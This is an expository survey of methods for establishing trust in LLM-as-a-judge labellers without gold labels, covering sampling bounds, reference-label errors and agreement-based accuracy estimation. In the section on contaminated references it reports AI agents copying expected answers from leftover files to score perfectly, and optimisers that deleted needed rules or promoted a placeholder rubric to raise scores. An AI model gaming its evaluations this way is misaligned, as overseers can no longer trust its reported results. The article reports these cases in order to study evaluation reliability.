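# Establishing Trust in Automated Labellers Without Reference Labels

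## Labellers, reference labels and how accuracy is normally measured

An automated labeller is a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam and not spam, or correct and incorrect. Since about 2023 the program has often been a large language model, which receives an item and written instructions and returns a label. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge and use it mainly to grade the output of other language models, because human graders are slow and expensive. To check whether a labeller can be trusted, they normally compare some of its labels with reference labels, which people already accept as correct. In many settings nobody has reference labels, so trust has to be based on some other source of information about which labels are true.

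Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, has proposed a questioning procedure called the No-Data Algorithm for establishing trust in labellers without reference labels. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) uses the word "evaluator" for any labeller under examination, whether a hand-written program, a trained classifier or a language model. A language model in this role is called a model judge.

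Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot in West Frisian and needs to know which of its answers are acceptable. The language has roughly half a million speakers, most of them in the Dutch province of Friesland. For one experiment, de Wynter assembled 1,015 pairs of a user's request and an answer by the model GPT-4o, had them professionally translated into West Frisian, and had four native speakers label them. The speakers used a rubric, a list of six yes-or-no criteria: the answer is in West Frisian, makes sense and suits the culture (including its units of measurement), is correct, is grammatical, is complete, and follows the user's instructions. An answer counts as acceptable only if it meets all six. The rule that turns the six results into one label is called the aggregator.

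### The true labelling and its stand-in

In de Wynter's notation, X is the set of items and Y is the set of labels, here 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. A function f: X → Y gives every item its true label. The evaluator is another function, E: X → Y, and its accuracy is the share of items on which E(x) = f(x). E is needed because nobody has f, either as a program or as a complete list of labels.

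De Wynter also assumes that f = σC, where C is the rubric and σ is the aggregator. The true label is then whatever the criteria and the rule for combining them produce, so it depends on the rubric's author. If the company forgets a criterion about rudeness, the true label for a rude answer that meets the other criteria is "acceptable", and no comparison with f will expose the omission.

Since f is unavailable, researchers use a reference label, often called a gold label, in place of f(x) on some items. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Several people rate each item, the researchers merge the ratings into one label per item, and they take high agreement between those labels and the judge's as a sign of a good judge. Because people make mistakes and disagree, this procedure directly measures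 agreement with the reference labels, and it measures accuracy only to the extent that those labels match f.

Labelled items are used both to build a model judge and to measure its accuracy, and each use needs its own items. Developers try several models and instruction wordings and keep the best, guided by labelled items called the development set. They then measure accuracy on a separate test set, which they leave untouched until these choices are final. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, found much the same sequence across published uses of model judges: defining the cases and criteria, tuning the judge, scoring everything, then reporting how well the scores correlate with some reference.

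### How a labelled test works

Suppose the company draws n answers at random from everything the chatbot has written and pays native speakers to label them. It scores each answer 1 if the evaluator's label matches the reference label and 0 if not. The average score is the measured accuracy, Â. The company wants to know A, the accuracy over all the answers, including those no speaker has read. Because the draw is random, each score has expected value A, so Â equals A on average.

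Any single Â can still miss. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often it misses by a given amount. In the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) give in their course notes at Georgia Tech, restated for accuracy, it reads:

P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more. A margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence means that ε = 0.05 and the right side must be at most 0.05. Then 2nε² must be at least ln 40, about 3.689, so n must be at least 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, and the company needs 738 labelled answers. If the evaluator matches the reference label on 620 of them, its measured accuracy is 84%, and the company can be 95% confident that its accuracy on all the answers is between 79% and 89%.

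Other versions of the calculation give smaller numbers. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification*, from Dive into Deep Learning, uses a one-sided inequality without the factor of 2. A company that worries only about overrating its evaluator could use that version and label 600 items. The chapter also uses the normal approximation, which would lower the figure to about 400 but is exact only as n approaches infinity. Under all three methods, halving the margin takes four times as many labels. With the two-sided bound, a margin of 2.5 points needs 2,952 labelled items and a margin of 1 point needs 18,445. De Wynter's test portion of 515 items would give a margin of just under 6 points.

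The formula does not depend on the number of unlabelled answers, so 738 labels work as well for a million answers as for ten thousand. It also does not depend on how the evaluator works, so the company can test a model whose internals are secret as easily as a ten-line program. All the information about the truth comes from the native speakers, and the mathematics only generalises from the answers they read to the rest.

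That extension requires that the sample be drawn at random and that nobody chose the evaluator by looking at the test labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore recommends tuning the judge on data separate from the human-labelled sample and picking that sample at random. The second condition is easy to break, since comparing judges takes little effort. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built 60 judges for one task by crossing ten models, three levels of detail in the prompt and two levels of reasoning effort. With 60 candidates, one may well look good by luck. Keeping all 60 estimates within 5 points at once, with the same 95% confidence, requires 1,557 items instead of 738. The larger sample is enough only if the candidates were fixed in advance, because a designer who reads the test errors,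 rewrites the prompt and tests again on the same items is using the test set as a development set.

### Where reference labels are missing

The obstacle for West Frisian is that it has virtually no labelled data, according to a classification of the world's languages that De Wynter cites. Researchers increasingly apply model judges to such languages but still validate them mostly in English, according to the survey in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026). Hoeffding's inequality can't turn an English test into a margin of error for Frisian, because English answers are not a random sample of Frisian ones. There is also evidence against assuming that the English result carries over. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study of five judges in 25 languages with an average agreement of about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale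 on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was even lower in languages with little data.

New tasks lack labels for a different reason. *VIDEE* (2025), which presents a system for building text analyses from AI agents, starts from a "No-Ground-Truth" assumption. People once had to collect labelled examples to train a classifier, and they could use some of them as a test set. A user who builds a classifier by writing a prompt never collects these examples. The system therefore uses model judges to assess the results, but does not assess the judges themselves.

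In specialist fields, the people who could supply labels have other work to do. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) concerns an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Faculty members can rarely score all the generated material, and without expert scores for every response it is hard to tell whether a judge suits the task. The shortage is partly a matter of price. De Wynter's annotators earned at least 28.70 dollars an hour. Assuming five minutes per answer, four of them would need 246 hours in total to label 738 answers, which would cost about 7,060 dollars. A company could pay that, so in the Frisian case reference labels are usually missing because nobody has paid for them, as someone did for de Wynter's dataset.

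No amount of money solves the problem when people cannot check the work at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses tasks of this sort, in which AI systems would carry out open-ended safety research that human reviewers struggle to judge. Better tools and better training for reviewers would help, but according to the paper they would probably not be enough, because human judgement has limits. A method that needs no reference labels can save money in Friesland, but for work that nobody can check it may be the only option, and nobody could confirm afterwards that it had worked.

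### Three grounds for trust

De Wynter's note *The No-Data Algorithm* (2025) names three ways to argue that a labeller works: testing it statistically against labels, as above; assuming its competence on faith; and formally proving a guarantee from stated premises. De Wynter argues that only a proof is left without reference labels, because the statistical test requires labels and faith is not science.

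Much of the field nevertheless takes automated judges on faith. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text and found 61 that used an automated judge to decide correctness. Only 14 of them (23%) had checked the judge against human judgements. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of the wider literature on language generation, which found that fewer than 8% of model judges had been validated. Some researchers who did not check their judge may have relied on someone else's validation of the same model, but if the task was different, they were assuming that the validation still applied.

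The options in de Wynter's elimination are not fully separate. Statistics can use data other than reference labels, such as how often several judges agree, or how often a judge changes its verdict after an edit that should make no difference. These counts are evidence about accuracy only under some further assumption, so they fall somewhere between de Wynter's statistics and faith. A proof that an evaluator's labels are probably correct also needs assumptions, at least one of which must be about f.

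The slides for de Wynter's talk, *On Interpreting Measurement with LLMs*, illustrate the underlying difficulty with a puzzle. You are lost in New York, and a stranger who claims to work for a travel agency offers directions. You used to be able to look up the agency's rating, but ratings can be faked, much as a language model can memorise a benchmark. You can tell whether the stranger is lying only if you already know the way, in which case you wouldn't need to ask.

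As stated, the puzzle would rule out every test of every expert. It is no longer convincing once the person asking knows part of the truth. In a labelled test, the company knows the right label for 738 answers and asks about the others. In the case de Wynter considers, the company has no labels but has a rubric, so it knows which questions decide whether an answer is acceptable but not how much weight each one carries. This may not be enough, because someone who reads no Frisian can know that grammar matters and still be unable to say whether a given sentence is grammatical.

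### A model, a prompt or a set of labels

"Trusting the judge" can mean trusting a language model such as GPT-4.1, trusting that model with one particular prompt, or trusting one finished set of labels.

A labelled test normally measures a model together with a prompt, and the prompt can affect the result a good deal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, using two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. On the ten questions in this part of the study, the change of wording reversed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. The sample is small and the models are old, but *JudgeSense* (2026) found a similar effect with 25 judges. Rewording an instruction lowered a judge's agreement with itself on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practically meaningful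 effect.

A good accuracy figure can hide such differences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 60 judges averaged 96.5% accuracy at marking exam answers right or wrong, and the design of the judge rarely changed that figure much. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting a wrong answer, varied much more. Detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by as much as 56.1 points. The 96.5% figure needs some care, because every judge was given the verified answer and the researchers settled most of the reference verdicts by near-unanimous vote among the same judges.

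The same model with the same prompt can produce different labels on different runs, and the accuracy of those labels can differ too. When Yagubyan repeated identical comparisons 50 times, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on each question disagreed with the majority verdict for that question. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary material would probably produce less disagreement.

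Hoeffding's inequality can be used for any of the three, provided the sample comes from the right population. Checking a finished set of labels requires a sample from that set, regardless of who or what produced it. Checking a model with a prompt requires a sample of the answers it will have to label, and the model's version must stay fixed. That can be difficult because providers may update or withdraw proprietary models without notice, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out. Checking a model as such would require a random sample of all the prompts and tasks that people might give it, and nobody has a list of those. De Wynter's note accordingly limits the No-Data Algorithm to trust in a prompt, and the paper leaves trust in a model as an open question.

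## What reference labels can and cannot show about a labeller

The usual argument for trusting a labeller is that it matched the reference labels, so it labels correctly. This argument assumes that the reference labels are correct and that they are independent of the labeller, so that the two do not share answers or mistakes. It also assumes that the reference labels come from the kind of data the labeller will be used on, and that matching them requires the skill being tested.

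### Errors and disagreement in human references

For yes-or-no labels, a labeller's agreement with the references differs from its true accuracy by at most the share of references that are wrong, because only items with a wrong reference can make the two differ. If 10% of the references are wrong, a labeller that agrees with 90% of them has a true accuracy between 80% and 100%. This uncertainty adds to the sampling margin, and more reference labels of the same quality do not reduce it.

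Disagreement between raters gives some idea of the share of wrong references, which nobody knows directly. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected expert judgements under favourable conditions. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions that were meant to have one clear answer, along with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people then graded each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or "not sure", with the solution in front of them. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no consensus or settled on "not sure". Any accuracy figure from this dataset therefore describes the clearer cases, while a labeller in use would also have to judge unclear ones.

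Most datasets would not reveal such disagreement, because they have a single annotation per item, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) points out.

References can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that turned contract reviewers' feedback into labels. When a certain phrase was missing from the record, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the AI agent under test correctly flagged the omission, but the faulty label made this look like a mistake. An optimiser that automatically rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score then deleted the tax rules, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

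### References that are not independent

A test cannot show how accurate an evaluator is if the evaluator has seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it usually means that test items have ended up in a model's training data. Wahi reports a cruder form, in which agents analysing contracts found the expected answers in files left over from earlier runs and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. The cheating came to light because one expected answer treated a full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would have done.

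References also lose their independence when a model writes them. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of these answers and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

Wahi's own benchmark for code quality shows how such references are made. Senior engineers scored 15 of its 54 code directories. Wahi tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, on a five-point scale, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that the paper argues against this practice, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark. A judge tuned on the 15 human-scored directories matched 80% of their labels exactly, but only 51.9% across all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to the judge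 overfitting to the few examples used for tuning. But a model labelled those 39 directories, so errors in its labels may explain some of the drop.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that scoring models against a weaker model's answers can even reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as references for two better models. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so each model matches the judge whenever both are wrong. A therefore matches the judge on 95 questions and B on only 85. B scores lower, despite being more accurate, because every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against it.

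The full reversal requires the better models to be right wherever the judge is right, which is only roughly true of real models. Dorner and colleagues also tried a realistic case, using Llama 3 70B to label MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model gets 79% of the questions right. Its labels heavily changed the ranking of ten leading models from 2024 but did not reverse it.

Human references are not necessarily independent of the judge either, because a judge fine-tuned on human ratings inherits the raters' inconsistencies, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

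### References from other data

Researchers validate multilingual judges mostly in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* surveys 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other accepted labels in at least one language. In two they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in eight they checked nothing. In one of the 23, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where there was the least reason to doubt it.

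Three of the eight papers without any check used their judges in languages with little data, including Nepali and Yorùbá. One of them, by Thakur and colleagues, treated the judge's preferences in 18 languages as the gold labels. In work that the survey cites, Watts and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people when scoring answers directly, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores where human opinions differed, most strongly in languages with less data or a non-Latin script.

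The data can change even if the language stays the same. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's agreement with the truth can depend on which model wrote the answers. If the company in the Frisian example validates its evaluator on answers by GPT-4o and then switches to a newer chatbot, the accuracy it measured may not hold for the new chatbot's answers.

### References that an evaluator can match without the skill

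Suppose experts approve 90% of a chatbot's answers, and a judge approves 90% of them at random. Both approve 81% of the answers and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82%. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, the judge's verdicts can be uncorrelated with the true ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if they kept their approval rates but gave their verdicts independently. The random judge has a kappa of 0.

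Other measures of error have the same weakness. In an early prototype of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it silently scored every item 3 out of 5. The average distance from the human scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system promoted the placeholder as the best prompt.

Kappa does not help when labels follow some superficial feature of the text, such as its length. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a measure for this called validation power. For a set of labels L and an input mode M, it is

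VP(L; M) = a_hum(L; M) − a_imp(L; M)

Here a_hum is the human ceiling, which is people's agreement with the labels. a_imp is the best agreement reached by a fixed family of "impoverished" predictors, which have no access to the quality being labelled. For example, one uses only the length of a text, and another uses only its character patterns, punctuation, formatting and hedging words. Both terms are corrected for chance. The input mode is either one answer at a time or two answers side by side. If validation power is near zero, a judge can match people's agreement with the labels by using only surface features, so its agreement is no evidence of its skill.

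Chen and colleagues ran such predictors on public label sets. Choosing between two answers, where guessing is right 50% of the time, the surface predictor matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. It matched 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which test models that predict people's preferences, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. RewardBench's designers tried to stop length from giving away the preferred answer by keeping that answer from being the longer one. As a result, picking the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of the pairs.

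The worst case was a set of scientific claims, where the surface predictor was right 99.6% of the time. The labels in that set came from how each text had been generated, without an independent reading. RM-Bench, the least predictable of the public sets, varies the style of its answers by design.

The labels are partly predictable whether answers are scored one at a time or in pairs. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring answers one at a time had hidden the problem, contrasting 0.30 for MT-Bench in that mode with 67.4% in pairs, but only the first figure is corrected for chance. On the corrected scale, the paired figure for MT-Bench is 0.348, only slightly higher, and for RewardBench the paired figure is lower (0.249 against 0.303).

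These results set a baseline for how often a judge could match human votes using only length and formatting. Matching 70% of the MT-Bench votes is almost no evidence that a judge uses anything else, but a judge that matches 90% must be using other information, which might still be of the wrong kind. The results do not prove that any judge relies on length or formatting, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the human voters simply preferred longer answers. The results also supply only a_imp, whereas validation power requires a human ceiling for each set as well.

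### Assuming that the judge knows

One alternative to using references with these problems is to rely on a capable model's general knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with their graded responses. They used five of the six models as judges and took the majority of five runs as each verdict. Because the same models had answered the questions, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer itself. They compared the judges' verdicts with the experts' under several conditions, including one with no reference answer and one with a correct answer written by a person. The table gives Cohen's kappa for marking single responses as correct or incorrect.

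| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got right, human reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

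Without a reference answer, the four stronger judges were much worse at grading questions they had answered wrong than questions they had answered correctly. Yi graded both kinds poorly. The questions a model gets wrong are probably also harder to grade, but that can't fully explain the gap, because a reference answer sharply raised agreement on those same questions. The small Qwen model with a reference did better than GPT-4o without one.

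When GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair, writing its own reference first lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human-written one and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Answers by GPT-4o that people had verified gave 0.61, so an expert can get most of the benefit by checking a model's answer instead of writing one.

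All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones would answer more of the questions and so should be able to judge more of them, but someone still needs the correct answers to find out which ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives an example from a field where models were still weak. On the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears public procurement appeals, three models scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the exam, its results differed substantially from the examiners'.

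A judge can also recognise a feature but misjudge its significance. One of Wahi's judges gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that silently discarded every error and contained production passwords. The judge praised the library's error handling as defensive.

An evaluation can need fewer reference answers than reference labels, because a single answer can serve for every response to the same question. Krumdick and colleagues needed 200 answers for 1,200 responses. But each of the finance questions took about an hour to write, answer and verify, and the method suits questions with one correct answer. A judge could not use a model answer in West Frisian, for example, to tell whether a differently worded sentence is grammatical.

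### Correcting a judge with a small labelled sample

A company that can afford only a few reference labels can use them to measure the judge's errors, then correct for those errors on a much larger set. The company then knows how often the chatbot fails, but not which of the judge's individual labels are right.

The correction depends on two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If R is the chatbot's true failure rate, the judge will flag this share of all answers:

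F = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · R

Suppose native speakers label 200 answers and find 40 bad ones. The judge flags 36 of the 40 bad answers and 32 of the 160 good ones, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. It then flags 34% of another 10,000 answers. Solving for the failure rate R gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%. Using the judge's raw flag rate would have overstated the failure rate by 14 percentage points.

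The estimate is uncertain, mostly because the two rates are estimated from only 200 labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the estimate into a test that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose the company wants to certify that the chatbot fails less than 25% of the time, with at most a 5% risk of certifying it wrongly. At a failure rate of exactly 25%, this judge would flag 37.5% of the answers. The test subtracts a safety margin from that figure, and the chatbot passes only if the percentage of answers flagged is below the result. The margin is 1.645 times the square root of the sum of three variances: one for the 10,000 flags, one for the estimated TPR and one for the estimated FPR. In this example the margin is 4.4 points, so the limit is 33.1% and the chatbot does not pass, because the judge flagged 34% of its answers. If the company had wrongly treated the two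 rates as exact, the margin would have been 0.8 points and the chatbot would have passed.

Adding a judge can make the test less reliable at detecting a good chatbot than using the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their method is more reliable. The judge in the example, with an accuracy of 82%, does not meet it, so the company should use only its 200 labels. The judge would meet the condition if its false positive rate were 5% instead of 20%.

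With few labels, the 5% risk is only approximate. Feng and colleagues describe it as guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. The company must also choose its judge on separate data, and the two rates must be the same in the labelled sample and the larger set, which is reasonable if both are random draws from the same answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two rates into its estimate in a similar way and offers a version for judges that perform unevenly across kinds of output. Neither method corrects bias in the human labels, which carries over to the result.

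### The limit of twice the data

Dorner and colleagues study how far a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed when a small set of human labels is combined with a large set of the judge's verdicts. One well-known method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score on the large set and removes its bias by adding the average difference between human and judge scores on the small set. The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n human labels give at most the precision that n / (1 − ρ²) human labels would give without the judge.

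The main theorem bounds ρ² at one half when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed, so a company that would otherwise need 1,000 still needs at least 500. A judge that meets this condition agrees with the truth no more often than one that approves every answer. For example, if 90% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, a judge that approves them all agrees with the truth 90% of the time.

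The result applies to scores of 0 or 1, items drawn uniformly at random and methods whose estimates are unbiased. It doesn't model which prompts are difficult for the judge. For judges that give graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. Sampling separately from different groups of items may do somewhat better. The limit is also looser when the judge is more reliable than the model it grades. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the reference labels can be worth up to four times as many. This could happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model grades a weak one.

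In experiments on MMLU with yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain never reached a factor of two. The theorem is therefore most relevant to new models that are better than any available judge, for which reference labels are also hardest to get.

All these methods need at least some labels. In the Frisian example, if the judge flags 34% of the answers, the implied failure rate is 20% when its true and false positive rates are 90% and 20%, but 40% when they are 70% and 10%. More unlabelled answers would give a more precise estimate of the share flagged, but they would not show which pair of rates is right.

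## Agreement between labellers as evidence of accuracy

Suppose the company has no labelled Frisian answers, only 10,000 unlabelled ones and one evaluator's verdict on each. The true labels might differ from the evaluator's on any number k of the answers, from 0 to 10,000, which gives an accuracy of 1 − k/10,000. The company sees the same data in every case, so the data fit every accuracy from 0 to 1. Collecting more unlabelled answers and more verdicts from the same evaluator does not narrow this range.

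Because of this inversion argument, any method for estimating accuracy without reference labels must add information from elsewhere, usually as an assumption. Adding judges is not enough, since any set of labels could still be the true one, however the judges voted. An assumption about how the judges' mistakes are related can help. Judges who make mistakes for unrelated reasons will seldom make the same ones, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right.

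### What independent errors add

Suppose two judges give yes-or-no labels. Judge 1 is wrong on a share e₁ of the items, judge 2 is wrong on a share e₂, and both are wrong on a share e₁₂. They agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2 · e₁₂

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use equations of this kind to work back from agreement to accuracy. The company can count the agreement rate without any labels, but the equation has three unknowns. If the errors are independent, a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by the other no more likely, so e₁₂ = e₁ · e₂. Written with the accuracies p₁ and p₂, the equation becomes

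2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The agreement rate between two judges gives one equation with two unknowns, the judges' accuracies. A third judge adds one unknown but two equations, so the company can solve for all three accuracies.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Let u = 2p − 1, where p is a judge's accuracy, so that u is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. Then u₁u₂ = 0.48, u₁u₃ = 0.32 and u₂u₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives u₁² = 0.64, so u₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, then u₂ = 0.6 and u₃ = 0.4, and the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If it is −0.8, the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

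The mirror solution fits the agreement rates equally well. Assuming independence reduces the endless possibilities to two, but doesn't show which is correct. Platanios and colleagues choose between them by requiring every judge to be better than chance. This assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but it concerns the true labels, so the judges' outputs cannot confirm it. A few reference labels could replace it. If the company checks judge 1 on three randomly chosen items and goes with the majority result, it will pick the correct solution 97% of the time.

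The formula also requires the judges' mistakes to be independent across all answers, not just within the good answers and within the bad ones. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are bad, and each of three judges accepts every good answer but also accepts 40% of the bad ones. Each judge is 80% accurate. If their mistakes on bad answers are unrelated, any two judges will both be wrong on 16% of the bad answers, which is 8% of all answers. The formula assumes 4%, so it would estimate each judge's accuracy at 86%. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) calls the formula incorrect for this reason. The formula is correct under its own assumption, but that assumption fails when the judges are all less accurate on the same label.

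An older method avoids the problem by giving each judge a separate error rate for each true label. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, in which observers make mistakes and the true response may be unavailable. They assume only that the observers' errors are independent among items with the same true label. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) sets out the calculation for automated classifiers. A program starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

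1. It treats the current guess as the truth and counts how often each judge gives each label to items of each supposed type. It also estimates what share of the items belongs to each type.
2. It uses these rates to recalculate, for every item, the probability of each label.

The program stops when the numbers no longer change. As an example of step 2, take the judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and assume that half of all items are "yes". Judge 1 votes yes and the other two vote no. The weight for "yes" is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, and the weight for "no" is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability of "yes" is 49%, so the best judge's vote almost cancels out the other two.

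Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that when three judges' errors are independent within each label, there are always two equally good solutions, the true one and the one with the two labels swapped throughout. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's method to model judges, picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This adds the assumption that the majority is usually right.

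### Judges that share their mistakes

Now suppose the three judges are the same model sold under three names, and the model is 60% accurate. The judges agree on every item, so all three products equal 1, and each u is 1 or −1. After discarding the mirror solution, the company concludes that all three judges are perfect. Dawid and Skene's method gives the same result if it starts from the majority vote, because that vote matches every judge's labels, so the estimated error rates are all zero.

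When the judges' errors overlap less, the formula still overestimates accuracy, but by a smaller amount. For example, three yes-or-no judges might each be 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.39 between any two judges' errors, a value from a study of language models described below. Each pair would then agree on 80.5% of the items, and the formula would estimate each judge's accuracy at 89%.

Platanios and colleagues found shared errors even in a system whose designers had tried to avoid them. The system sorted noun phrases into categories such as rivers and fruit, using classifiers that looked at different evidence, such as the adjectives or the verbs that appear with a phrase on web pages. The researchers had about 20,000 labelled examples for each of 15 categories and used the labels only to check their estimates. Estimates from the formula for three independent judges differed from the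 true error rates by an average of 2.8 percentage points, a large error when many of those rates are below 10%. Some estimates were impossible under the method's own assumptions. On average, the measured rate of joint mistakes differed from the rate predicted under independence by about eight times the predicted rate.

They therefore also tried a method that allows the classifiers' errors to depend on each other. With N classifiers there are 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, counting the joint ones, but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement equations. Four classifiers give 15 unknowns and 11 equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. The method picks the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the data allow. With four classifiers, this brought the estimates to within 0.5 points of the true error rates on average and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. In a second test,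 classifiers matched brain scans to passages of a novel, and the estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

These results are good, but the method still fills in the missing information by assuming that the judges are about as independent as they could be. If three judges are identical, the most independent solution that fits is one in which none of them makes any errors, so the method would also estimate that they are perfect.

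### How often language models are wrong together

Language models learn from much of the same text, so there is reason to expect them to share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they do. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from a dataset called MNLI, each with labels from 100 people, and took the most common human label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

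n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Nine judges are therefore worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same error correlation, φ, could never raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, which reduced the value of the nine judges to 1.9 votes.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If judges with the same individual accuracy had made their errors independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The table compares ways of combining the nine votes on MNLI, two other language tests and RewardBench.

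| Test | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene's method | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

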